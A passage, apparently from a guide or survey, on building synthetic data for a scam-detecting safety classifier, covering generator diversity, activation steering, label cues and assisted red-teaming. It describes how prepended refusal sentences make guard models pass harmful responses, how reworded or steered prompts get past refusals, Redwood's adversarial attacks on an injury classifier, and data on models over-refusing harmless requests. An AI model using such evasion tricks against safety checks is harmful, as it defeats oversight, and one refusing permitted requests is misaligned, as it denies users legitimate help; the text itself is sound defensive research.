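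This exchange suggests that repeated drafts from one model are less varied than drafts from several people, and that switching models narrows the gap without closing it. The evidence does not support the claim that models have only two ideas about time, or a precise estimate of how many ideas they lose. None of these teams tested drafts of harmful requests. The evidence is also limited for the scam project because Davey and colleagues covered English, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese but not Hindi or Arabic.

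### Personas, topic lists and several generators

A common remedy is to give the generator a *persona*, a description of who is supposedly writing. The team might ask for one request from a 19-year-old in debt and another from a call-centre manager with a sales target. Schaeffer and colleagues tested something similar with the metaphors. Telling a model it was a poet known for startling imagery greatly increased the spread of the embeddings, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the labelling model could classify. But the persona may have changed the wording more than the ideas, because the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance, and the share of responses the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled.

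Personas also stop helping when a team reuses them. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people with specified traits such as age, income and party loyalty. When they repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. The scam team would do better with 50 personas used once each than with five used ten times each. Changing the wording of the instructions between calls also helps. Rewording the questions and shuffling the answer options reduced the error against real survey results by 21%.

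A *topic list* relies on models being better at listing varied answers in one call than at producing them one call at a time. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of answers in a single call, the average distance from the requested distribution fell from 0.52 to 0.03. That was an easy case because the instructions contained the right proportions. On the survey questions, GPT-4o had to supply the proportions itself, but a single request for the distribution of answers still reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.22.

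The technique in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask the model to state probabilities, but these may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the technique did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with a version that asked for probabilities.

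For the family-emergency cell, the team could ask the generator for 60 combinations of relative, mishap and payment method in one call. A fraud investigator could remove the implausible ones and add some from real cases. The generator could then write one draft for each combination. The investigator's additions matter most, because the generator's list may omit the same things its drafts do.

The other popular remedy is to use several generators. In Davey and colleagues' figures, changing models closed about half the similarity gap between one model and a group of people. This helps, but models from different companies can still share habits, and mixing them has side effects on safety.

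Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested those side effects. They had models write new answers to about 15,000 everyday questions from a dataset with human answers. One Llama model wrote all the answers in the single-source version, while four models of similar size shared the work in the multi-source version. They repeated this with small, medium and large generators, then fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on the results. Models trained on multi-source data predicted human text better than models trained on single-source data, so the mixture preserved more of the range of human writing.

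Schaffelder and Gatt then sent the trained models harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, and they counted responses that scored at least 4 on both as dangerous. They compared four versions of the 8B model (single-source, multi-source, human-written and untouched). The version trained on single-source data produced 36.3% of the dangerous responses, compared with the 25% expected from an even split.

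When the 70B model was fine-tuned on data from a single generator, dangerous responses became less common as the generator grew from small to medium, but with data from several generators, they became more common as the generators grew. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each refuse consistently but in different ways, so a model trained on all of them receives conflicting signals. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Mixing generators also changed the style of the data, and the judge was itself the 70B model before fine-tuning.

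The experiment used everyday questions, so the scam team can't use it to decide how many generators they need, but it does give them a reason to treat requests and responses differently. Several generators can write the requests, where unusual wording is welcome. If several also write the refusals, someone should check that the generators refuse the same things before the team trains an assistant on their responses. Training a classifier instead reduces this risk because its labels can all follow one policy, although experiments on whether more varied data improves guard models have had mixed results.

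### Steering a model's internal activations

Prompts are not the only way to change what a generator writes. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, its *activations*. In *activation steering*, developers add another vector to them:

h ← h + λv

Here h is the original activation vector, v points towards the trait the team wants, and λ sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to average the activations for examples that have the trait, average those for examples that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. Steering is attractive for safety data because a generator that declines to write harmful drafts on request may write them when steered. The team needs access to the model's internals, so the method works with open-weight models but not with a model available only through a company's website.

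Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tried this for four kinds of bad output: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and answers unfaithful to a source document. They replaced the examples of bad output in existing training sets with steered drafts, trained detectors on the result, and tested the detectors on unsteered responses. For comparison, they trained other detectors on prompted drafts.

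The best steering settings produced better detectors than prompting did for every kind of output except toxicity, but only 41 of the 136 settings beat prompting. The comparison also favours steering, because Deshpande and colleagues tried at least 28 settings for each kind against a single prompting run, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck.

Stronger steering (a higher λ) made the trait more obvious, but in seven of eight combinations of model and trait it also made the set of drafts more repetitive. Individual drafts were usually less affected, so a reviewer reading them one at a time could miss the problem. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the settings whose drafts showed the trait most clearly also tended to produce worse detectors.

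Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of three scores, for trait, coherence and diversity. This mean is low if any one score is low, so it rules out settings that give fluent copies of a single toxic rant. It correlated positively with detector performance for all four traits, but only moderately, at most 0.49 in the main experiment. It can help a team discard bad settings with little effort, but the team would still need to train a few detectors to choose among the rest.

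### What happens over repeated rounds

A model trained on this year's drafts may write next year's, so a small loss of variety could grow. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out in *Data Feedback Loops* when such growth has a limit. In each round of their setup, people add m new examples, the current model adds k, and developers train the next model on everything collected so far.

Their example is a set of photographs of women in hospitals, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell the two apart. A model that always gives the most likely label calls all of them nurses. When its labels are added to the training data, the next model is trained on an even smaller share of doctors. A model that samples its labels picks "nurse" two-thirds of the time and "doctor" one-third, so the proportions stay roughly the same.

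The result depends on δ, the most by which a model's outputs can differ from its own training data on whatever quantity the developers track, such as the share of nurses. Call the eventual error in the training data b. The model then has an error of at most b + δ. Its outputs make up a fraction k/(m + k) of the new data and the rest is human and has no error, so in the long run the worst case satisfies

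b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ)

Solving this gives b = (k/m)δ, and adding the model's own δ gives the bound:

model's error ≤ ((m + k)/m) × δ

If the scam team adds 2,000 human examples and 8,000 model examples in each round, the multiplier is 5. A δ of 2 percentage points could then grow to at most 10 points, however many rounds follow. With equal numbers of human and model examples, the multiplier is 2 and the limit is 4 points. With no new human examples, δ can grow without limit.

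The bound therefore requires a steady supply of human examples and a model that reproduces the proportions in its training data with an error that does not grow as the data does. Taori and Hashimoto tested what happens when a model is less faithful. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, for 13 rounds in which the model wrote 80% of the new text, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model used sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text, which exceeded the predicted limit.

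Current generators are closer to the second case than their settings suggest. A developer may have sampling switched on, but GPT-4o still answered A every time when Jang and colleagues asked for A 70% of the time. That 30-point gap is a departure from an instruction rather than from training data, so it is only a rough guide to δ. If δ were also 30 points, a multiplier of 5 would give a bound of 150 points, which provides no protection.

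The theory also assumes that the inputs always come from the same source and that the model supplies only the labels or answers. In the scam project, the generator writes the requests too, so the range of subjects can narrow from one round to the next. Edited drafts might not count towards the 2,000 human examples, because people's writing can also become less varied when they use a model's suggestions. The team needs requests from people who have not seen the drafts, and some of those people have to know about recovery scams, since the bound only limits how far the data drifts from what people contributed.

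## Finding wording that gives away the label

Repeated wording does more damage when it appears mostly under one label. The harmless half of the scam data includes refusals. If one generator wrote them, hundreds might contain the sentence "I can't help with that", while almost no harmful response does. A classifier can then classify those pairs correctly by recognising the sentence, without checking whether the rest of the response would help a fraudster. The sentence is a *label cue*, meaning wording that is correlated with a label in the data but isn't what makes the label right.

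Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and a fixed refusal sentence is much easier to recognise than a usable scam. The classifier may therefore miss a response that begins "I can't help with that, but such messages usually read as follows" and then supplies a finished scam message.

Even a rare cue can matter. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes classifiers trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones on data in which certain actors' names went with one verdict. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier misjudged every test review that paired the name with the opposite verdict. A frequency of 0.1%, which would be ten pairs in the scam dataset, had a significant effect even when the name occasionally appeared with the other verdict too. The exact percentages may not carry over from film reviews to scams.

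### Refusals that hide harm

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for this problem in guard models. They first counted the refusals among responses to harmful requests in two public training sets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". GR-Train, which is used to train guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, had 19,750 refusals, with 114 of them (0.58%) labeled "harmful".

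Most of these labels are probably correct, but the data contains almost no responses that refuse and then help anyway.

To test whether guards had learned the cue, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set and added a refusal sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request." They left the harmful content unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". They tried three refusal sentences and, as a control, three other sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris." The table gives the share of the 282 responses for which at least one of the three sentences, placed at the start, changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

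| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
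| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard recognised only 67.4% of the unaltered harmful responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Refusal sentences also changed verdicts when they were in the middle or at the end of responses. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, a refusal sentence at the end changed WildGuard's verdict on 59.4% of harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 1B's on 39.1%. For Llama Guard, that was about four-fifths of the harmful responses it had originally recognised.

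The guards reacted more to the idea of refusing than to any one word. Adding "fulfill your request" on its own never changed WildGuard's verdict. Adding "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%, and the same sentence with an apology in front changed 37.7%. Feng and colleagues also tried three differently worded refusals on seven guards, and they misled all seven. Apologies can also mislead model judges, which matters when a team uses a judge to filter its data.

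The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Feng and colleagues connect this to the synthetic safe responses in *Aegis2.0*. Google's Gemma wrote these responses under instructions to use several strategies: refuse directly, offer other help, explain the possible consequences, give educational information, or steer the conversation towards something safer. A guard trained on them learns that a safe answer needn't contain a refusal.

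This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gemma's responses don't supply the missing case of a refusal followed by harmful help. The Aegis guards also differ from the other guards in more than their data. A direct test would be to train the same guard twice, once with those responses and once without.

### Alarming words in requests

Requests can contain cues too. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that many researchers also use to build other datasets. They found an unusual number of overtly alarming phrases, such as "commit identity theft", "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". Some of these phrases, like the last one, contain no word that is alarming on its own.

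Many of the requests were also near-copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of requests within each set. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of mathematics word problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates. They made up 16% of its requests, compared with 3.5% of the matching sample.

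They then tested ten models on versions of the requests that kept the harmful intent but not the alarming wording. Models that had looked reasonably safe on the originals complied with most of these versions. Some of the change may be because the new versions really are harder to recognise as harmful, so it doesn't measure reliance on cues alone. But it is large enough that a high score on the original requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a fraudster who words his requests carefully.

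AdvBench and HarmBench are mainly collections of harmful requests, so a phrase in them gives away the label only when a team adds harmless requests. If the scam team took its harmful requests from one of them and had a generator write ordinary harmless ones about banking, "without getting caught" would appear only in the harmful requests. The classifier could then miss a harmful request without the phrase and flag a journalist who asks how courier scammers carry on for years without getting caught. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) reports that current guards rely too heavily on keywords that went with a label in training, and their performance drops significantly when the keywords change.

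A cue can also be an innocuous word. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied VLGuard, a dataset for teaching models that process images and text to refuse harmful questions. More than 80% of its safe questions began with "what", while "share" appeared only in unsafe ones. A LLaVA model fine-tuned on this data gave harmful answers to 0.23% of unsafe test questions. When Chen and colleagues reworded each question to begin with "What" and allowed three attempts, the figure rose to 55%. Rewordings that didn't begin with "What" had little effect. Making safe questions begin with "Share" raised their refusal rate from 4.5% to 92%.

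Sentence structure can be a cue even when the words vary. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 94% of questions correctly when they used their usual pattern and 40% when they used a pattern from another subject. It also kept giving the usual answer when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern.

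Shaib and colleagues also added sentence patterns from other parts of a model's training data to harmful requests. Patterns from reasoning exercises, which contained no refusals, lowered the refusal rate in nine of ten conditions, but patterns from mathematics data raised it in eight of ten. The effect on refusals is real but hard to predict. The scam team therefore has reason to count sequences of parts of speech as well as words, especially if the instructions for harmful and harmless drafts included different example sentences.

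### Harmless requests that get refused

Cues can also cause *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses harmless requests. An assistant trained on "blow up" only in requests about bombs may refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to models learning to refuse the harmless wording that surrounds harmful words in training requests.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether stock refusals make the problem worse. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety response began with a refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request. In another, they removed the refusal and kept the explanation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmless requests that look harmful drawn from two test sets, XSTest and OKTest:

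| Safety responses in training | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal and explanation | 39% | 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 refusals and explanation | 55% | 55% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% |

In the second row, every safety response opened with "Thank you for asking!" The phrase has nothing to do with danger, but the model answered far fewer harmless requests than it did with explanations alone. Any fixed opening is easy for the model to connect with alarming words in the request.

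Kim and Kim checked that connection by adding the refusal only to responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's answer rate on harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. With four other words, the rate stayed between 88% and 90%. About 51 training examples were enough to produce this effect.

Dropping refusals made the model slightly less safe on one test, where it complied with 6% of harmful requests instead of 2%. Another test and four sets of jailbreaks showed no consistent loss of safety. The model answered 80% of the harmless XSTest requests with explanations that named the specific problem, such as counterfeiting, and 66% with vague ones about "this kind of behavior".

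The models people use, which have had much more safety training, also react to single words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight such models tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that the models barely reacted to changed the rates by at most 2 points. The paper does not trace this sensitivity to training data, and all eight models have 27 billion parameters or fewer.

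They also hand-picked 24 words that they expected to reassure a model, such as words suggesting an educational or professional purpose. None of the six classes of words reduced refusals. A team should therefore test for cues instead of relying on what its members think a model will notice.

### Whether people or generators introduced the cue

People were writing wording that gives away the label into datasets long before models were. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of its sentences, and the word "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) also found a very large number of weaker links between words and labels in SNLI. They point out that instructions can lead all the writers to use the same wording, so hiring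 more writers removes personal habits but not shared ones.

The refusal cue in WildGuardMix appeared even though eight different models generated the responses. It came partly from those models and partly from how people designed the dataset. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent each model-written request to the models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the team moved those that didn't match the instruction. The models supplied the stock wording, but the instructions made it unlikely that a response would refuse and then help. If people had written the responses under the same two instructions, refusals would probably still have been associated with the safe label.

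The scam team can look for the source of a cue by counting it separately for each generator and for the human writers. If a phrase goes with one label only in a single generator's drafts, the link probably comes from that generator, and the team could have another generator rewrite those drafts. If the link appears across all the generators and human writers, the team should look at the instructions or at the subject itself. The team can't make this comparison with a finished public dataset such as AdvBench unless someone recorded who or what wrote each item.

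### Counting phrases and testing their effect

To find candidates, a program can list every run of one to five words and count how many items under each label contain it. It should count each item once, because a response that repeats a phrase six times is not six independent pieces of evidence. Gardner and colleagues then compare the counts with chance using a z-score:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

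Here n is the number of items that contain the phrase, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose "I can't help with that" appears in 1,200 responses and 99% of those have the label "safe", compared with 50% of all responses. Then

z = (0.99 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 1,200) ≈ 0.49 / 0.0144 ≈ 34

If the phrase were unrelated to the label, its share of safe responses would usually fall within a percentage point or two of 50%. The actual share differs from 50% by 34 times the typical chance variation.

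A program that checks thousands of phrases will find some large scores by luck, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a single test. Gardner and colleagues checked 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01 and divided that level by the number of words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a dataset of everyday knowledge, used the same correction on 3,852 words. It ignored words that appeared fewer than 20 times and flagged 83 of the rest.

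This threshold can miss rare cues. When the labels are evenly split, a phrase that appears n times, always in safe responses, has a z of √n, so it needs 25 appearances to reach 5. In the film-review experiment, a name in just 0.1% of the data affected the classifier. The same share of the scam data would be ten appearances. The team should therefore also read a list of rarer phrases that appear under only one label. If 28,000 phrases each appeared ten times, chance alone would put about 55 of them on that list, which someone could read in an afternoon.

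More data from the same process won't remove a cue. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who discards a fraction r of the items that combine the phrase with the "wrong" label. The phrase's share of the favoured label then settles at

p = 1 / (2 − r)

A share of 99% corresponds to an r of about 0.99. With four times as much data, the share would stay at 99% and z would double to 68.

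A phrase with a high z-score may still be relevant to harm. Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, because a word's meaning depends on context. That standard is too strict for safety data, where "here are the stolen card numbers" is real evidence of harm. The score can't show whether a classifier will use the phrase.

The team can use an insertion test to check whether a phrase gives away the label. It trains a small classifier on the draft dataset and runs it on 200 harmful responses that were not in the training data. Suppose the classifier catches 180 of them. When the team adds "I can't help with that" to each of the 180, the classifier catches only 120. When it adds a neutral sentence of the same length instead, the classifier catches 176. The refusal makes the classifier miss 60 responses, while the neutral sentence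 makes it miss 4. Feng and colleagues found that small guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, so a small test classifier may exaggerate the problem, which is safer than understating it.

The team can also delete refusals from safe responses and leave the explanations. If many verdicts change to "harmful", the classifier was relying on the refusals. A person should check some of the altered items, because an edit can change the right answer as well as the wording. Removing "without getting caught" from a request, for example, may remove the evidence that the user intends to deceive someone.

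Phrase counts miss cues that depend on combinations of words, and some traits can pass from one model to another through data with no visible cue. One quick extra check is to train a classifier on only the first sentence of each response. If it predicts the label much better than chance, the openings contain cues, even if no single phrase stands out.

### Removing the cues

*Rewriting* replaces the stock phrase with many variants. This helps, but Kim and Kim's 15 different refusals recovered only part of what the model had lost with a single fixed refusal. The variants were still refusals, and a model can learn to recognize refusals in general. The bigger problem for the scam classifier is that refusals appear only with the safe label, which rewording doesn't change.

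Contrasting pairs make wording a weaker clue to the label. The team can add harmful responses that begin with a refusal, safe responses that contain no refusal, and harmless requests that use alarming words. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the imbalance in their responses remained, so a team has to build pairs for the responses as well. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that, in a preliminary pilot, training on pairs with the same vocabulary but different intent substantially improved a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations.

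The edits that make the pairs have to keep the cue while changing whether the request is harmful. Gardner and colleagues show that edits remove a cue if they change the label about half the time, regardless of which words they alter. Suppose 100 requests contain "without getting caught" and 99 of them are harmful. If an editor keeps the phrase in every request but changes the label of half of them, about 50 of the edited requests will be harmful. If the editor instead makes requests harmless by deleting the phrase, the phrase will still appear almost only in harmful requests. In practice, edits to a set of yes-or-no questions changed the label a little less than half the time and removed nearly all the detectable cues. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time and left the pattern of cues mostly unchanged.

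*Rebalancing* changes how often the phrase appears under each label. Of the 1,200 scam responses with the stock refusal, 1,188 are safe and 12 are harmful. Deleting safe responses until the numbers match would leave only 24 responses with the phrase. The team could instead reword the refusal in 900 safe responses and add the phrase to 276 existing harmful ones. Each label would then have 288 responses with the phrase, and the dataset would keep all 10,000 pairs. The 900 new refusals would still need to appear in responses with harmful content too, or the classifier will learn to treat them as signs of a safe response instead.

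If a guard is already in use, its developers may be able to repair it without new data. Feng and colleagues located the internal components most involved in the refusal cue and switched them off. Across seven guards, the average failure rate on WildGuardMix's test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered responses, though GuardReasoner 1B still failed on 11.7%. Chen and colleagues tried removing harmful knowledge from LLaVA instead of teaching it to refuse. This made the model much less sensitive to "What" and "Share", but the most robust version gave irrelevant answers to 94% of unsafe questions.

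A rewriting model can also introduce new cues. If the scam team sends only the safe responses through it, any pattern in its writing, such as starting explanations with "It's important to remember", becomes a new sign of safety. "Thank you for asking!" caused the same problem. The team should send some harmful responses through the same model with the same instructions, vary where any added refusals appear, and repeat the phrase counts and insertion tests on the rewritten data.

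## Having people write with a model's suggestions

The scam team now needs items that its generator is bad at writing, such as harmful responses that open with a refusal, clumsily typed requests, and recovery scams. People can write these with varying amounts of help. A person might write alone, ask a model for a suggestion when stuck, edit a complete draft, or only choose among several drafts. The model supplies more of the text with each step from the first arrangement to the last. The work usually gets faster too, but the evidence on variety is less encouraging. No single experiment ranks all four arrangements, so the comparison must draw on several tasks.

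### Redwood's search for injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, gives the fullest account of people attacking a classifier with and without help. It describes a 2022 project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, would never continue a story by injuring someone. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then judged whether the fourth sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded it if so. The important failures were injuries that the classifier missed.

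The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it on the results.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, if they believed it described an injury. This produced 1,492 training snippets, but labellers judged only 46% of them injurious, so in their judgment the classifier was right to give the rest low scores.

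In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier failed to flag. That added 12,514 snippets, about eight times as many as people had written. Only 21% were injurious, so copying the label "injurious" onto every paraphrase would have mislabeled the other 79%. Because the paraphrases started from the contractors' plots, their new names and details didn't add new ways of getting hurt.

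For the third round, the team gave contractors a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, and clicking any word opened a list of replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most. Contractors could still type whatever they liked. This round added 4,904 snippets, of which 62% were injurious.

Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final classifier. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. The tool therefore cut the time to find a failure by over a third, and training on the attacks roughly doubled it.

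The retrained classifiers showed no such improvement on ordinary text. On 100,033 new snippets that nobody had written as attacks, the original classifier and the three retrained ones each missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, only a far larger test could reveal a difference.

After publication, a member of the team used the tool to build a much worse failure in about 40 minutes. In the new sentence, a character snaps out some words about patrol vehicles and personal watercraft, then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of an injury. In a retrospective that September, Redwood Research reported this example and regretted the overly positive tone of its first announcement.

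The retrospective gives several likely reasons for the weak result. The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while still including an injury, so they wrote borderline cases. Many also found a simple tactic that worked and wrote variations on it. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, describes two of these tactics. One was to explain that something had to happen to prevent an injury and then report that it didn't happen. The other was poetic description, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. Reusing a tactic is a sensible way to produce many attacks in a day, but it does little to reveal other weaknesses.

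Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of its attackers' writing without getting better at recognising injuries. Those signs would be a label cue that the attackers had created themselves. If so, the increase from 20 to 44 minutes may partly reflect that the contractors' usual tactics had stopped working. The classifier was also a small model that learned little from the attacks, so narrow attacks may not be the whole explanation.

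### Where a word-changing tool leads

The rewriting tool made some failures easier to reach than others. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for a text x. When the writer clicks on the word in position i, a second model proposes words that could plausibly fill the gap, and the tool sorts each candidate w by

s(x with w in position i), lowest first

The writer picks a word near the top of the list, clicks on another position and repeats. Someone who follows the list lowers the score one word at a time, and will reach failures that a series of small, plausible changes can produce from the starting text. After thirty replacements, a sentence about a sword fight will usually still be about a sword fight. To turn it into a widow's letter, the writer would have to change most of the words at once. The half-changed versions would make little sense, and some might raise the score, so a writer following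 the list would have no reason to start.

The same would happen with scams. If someone started from a request for a text message about a frozen bank account, the tool might suggest replacing "frozen" with "paused" and "bank" with "credit union", and after a few more changes the classifier might miss the request. The team would learn something about how its classifier handles fake bank messages, but nothing about recovery scams unless someone had started from one.

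This steering effect is an inference from how the tool works, because Ziegler and colleagues timed the attacks but didn't compare the kinds of failure people found with and without help. They report that their own researchers, using the same tool with different rules of thumb, produced more blatant failures than the contractors did, so the tool evidently doesn't determine what people find. But contractors paid to produce attacks will tend to use the easiest tactic, so the team should vary the starting texts and limit how many attacks may use one tactic. Redwood suggested retraining after each of many small batches, so that a tactic stops working before it fills the dataset.

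### Asking for suggestions

Redwood's tool proposed single words, but in *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested a model that proposed whole questions, which they called a generative annotation assistant. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. In most versions of the task, they also earned a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. Workers with an assistant could press a button for a suggested question, then accept, edit or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggested the answer. Workers could then keep asking until they saw a question they liked, so the task was close to choosing among drafts.

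The researchers ran 20 versions of the task, collected 2,000 checked questions in each and trained a new question-answering model on each set. In the version without a bonus or an adversary, the simplest assistant cut the median time per question from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds, while the rate at which questions fooled a model stayed at about 0.6%.

The table shows five of the versions in which people tried to fool a model. The assistants in these rows were trained on AdversarialQA, a set of questions people had written to fool earlier models. They first offered either their most probable questions or the ones that the target model answered worst. The last two columns give the newly trained models' scores, out of 100, on questions written to fool the older model BERT and on a mixture of question sets from other domains.

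| Help given | Seconds per question | Fooled the model | Score on questions aimed at BERT | Score on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Question, most probable first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 36.9 | 56.8 |
| Question, hardest first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 34.9 | 56.7 |
| Question and answer, most probable first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Question and answer, hardest first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 36.2 | 55.2 |

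Suggesting both the question and the answer made people faster and up to five times as likely to fool the model. Suggesting a hard question without an answer slowed them slightly, presumably because a strange question takes time to check or repair. The time per successful attack fell from 81 minutes with no help to 11 minutes in the last row.

The final column matters more for blind spots. All 15 versions that combined an assistant with an adversary produced models that scored worse on other domains than the model trained on unassisted attacks. The losses were 0.4 to 3.6 points in some versions and 4.3 in the worst. With only 2,000 questions per version, some of these differences could be noise, but it would be surprising for all 15 to score worse by chance.

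The largest gains came on questions aimed at BERT, which belong to the same collection the assistant was trained on. Bartolo and colleagues likewise conclude that an assistant helps most when the test resembles its training material. An assistant trained on last year's scam requests could therefore help people write many successful attacks of the same kind. The success rate is also a poor guide to the value of the data, because the version in this table that fooled the model most often produced the model that did worst on other domains.

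People used the assistants less than you might expect, asking for an average of 0.73 suggestions per question when they chose the answer themselves and 0.91 when the assistant proposed it. Both averages are below one, so people must have written some questions without any suggestions, even in the assisted versions.

### Editing drafts that are already complete

People given finished drafts to edit may barely change them. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). They chose existing pairs that were ambiguous for a trained model and had GPT-3 write similar ones. They then kept the half of the new pairs on which the trained model's predictions had varied most during its training. Two crowdworkers reviewed each remaining pair. Each worker either discarded the pair or labelled it,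 revising it first if they wished, and saw no proposed label.

The workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, and 107,885 entered the dataset. Only 3.54% of those contained a revision. Individual workers edited more often than that, because Liu and colleagues kept a revision only when both workers had revised the pair. Even so, GPT-3 wrote the vast majority of the published text, and 74% of the revisions left a sentence between one word shorter and two words longer. Most edits fixed awkward English or ambiguity.

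Light editing was partly deliberate. In pilot tests, workers who revised freely often reintroduced the wording that reveals labels in older, human-written datasets. Liu and colleagues therefore asked for minimal changes and told workers to discard anything that needed extensive repair. In practice, the workers mainly labelled and selected examples.

The dataset was still good, perhaps because of this. A model trained on WANLI beat one trained on MultiNLI, a human-written dataset about four times as large, on all eight tests from other sources. Accuracy rose from 78% to 89% on one test of misleading word overlap and from 32% to 41% on questions people wrote to defeat models. WANLI also had weaker label cues. A simple classifier given only the second sentence predicted the label correctly 41.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% for an equal amount of MultiNLI and 33% for random guessing.

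This is strong evidence that mostly machine-written data can be useful. It is weaker evidence that the editing step helps, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with each part of the process removed in turn. Much of the gain may come from the choice of ambiguous examples and the filter.

Editing also did little to add the kinds of examples GPT-3 had trouble writing. The example pairs given to GPT-3 were evenly divided among the three labels, but only 15% of the finished pairs were contradictions. GPT-3 had trouble producing contradictions, probably because it was trained on mostly coherent text. The workers labelled the pairs they received correctly, but nobody was assigned to write the missing contradictions. If the scam team's generator keeps turning requests for recovery scams into ordinary investment scams, the team's editors may likewise correct the grammar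 and category without writing the missing recovery scams.

### Whether different people's texts become alike

These projects measured success on a task. Other researchers have compared the texts that different people write with the same assistant.

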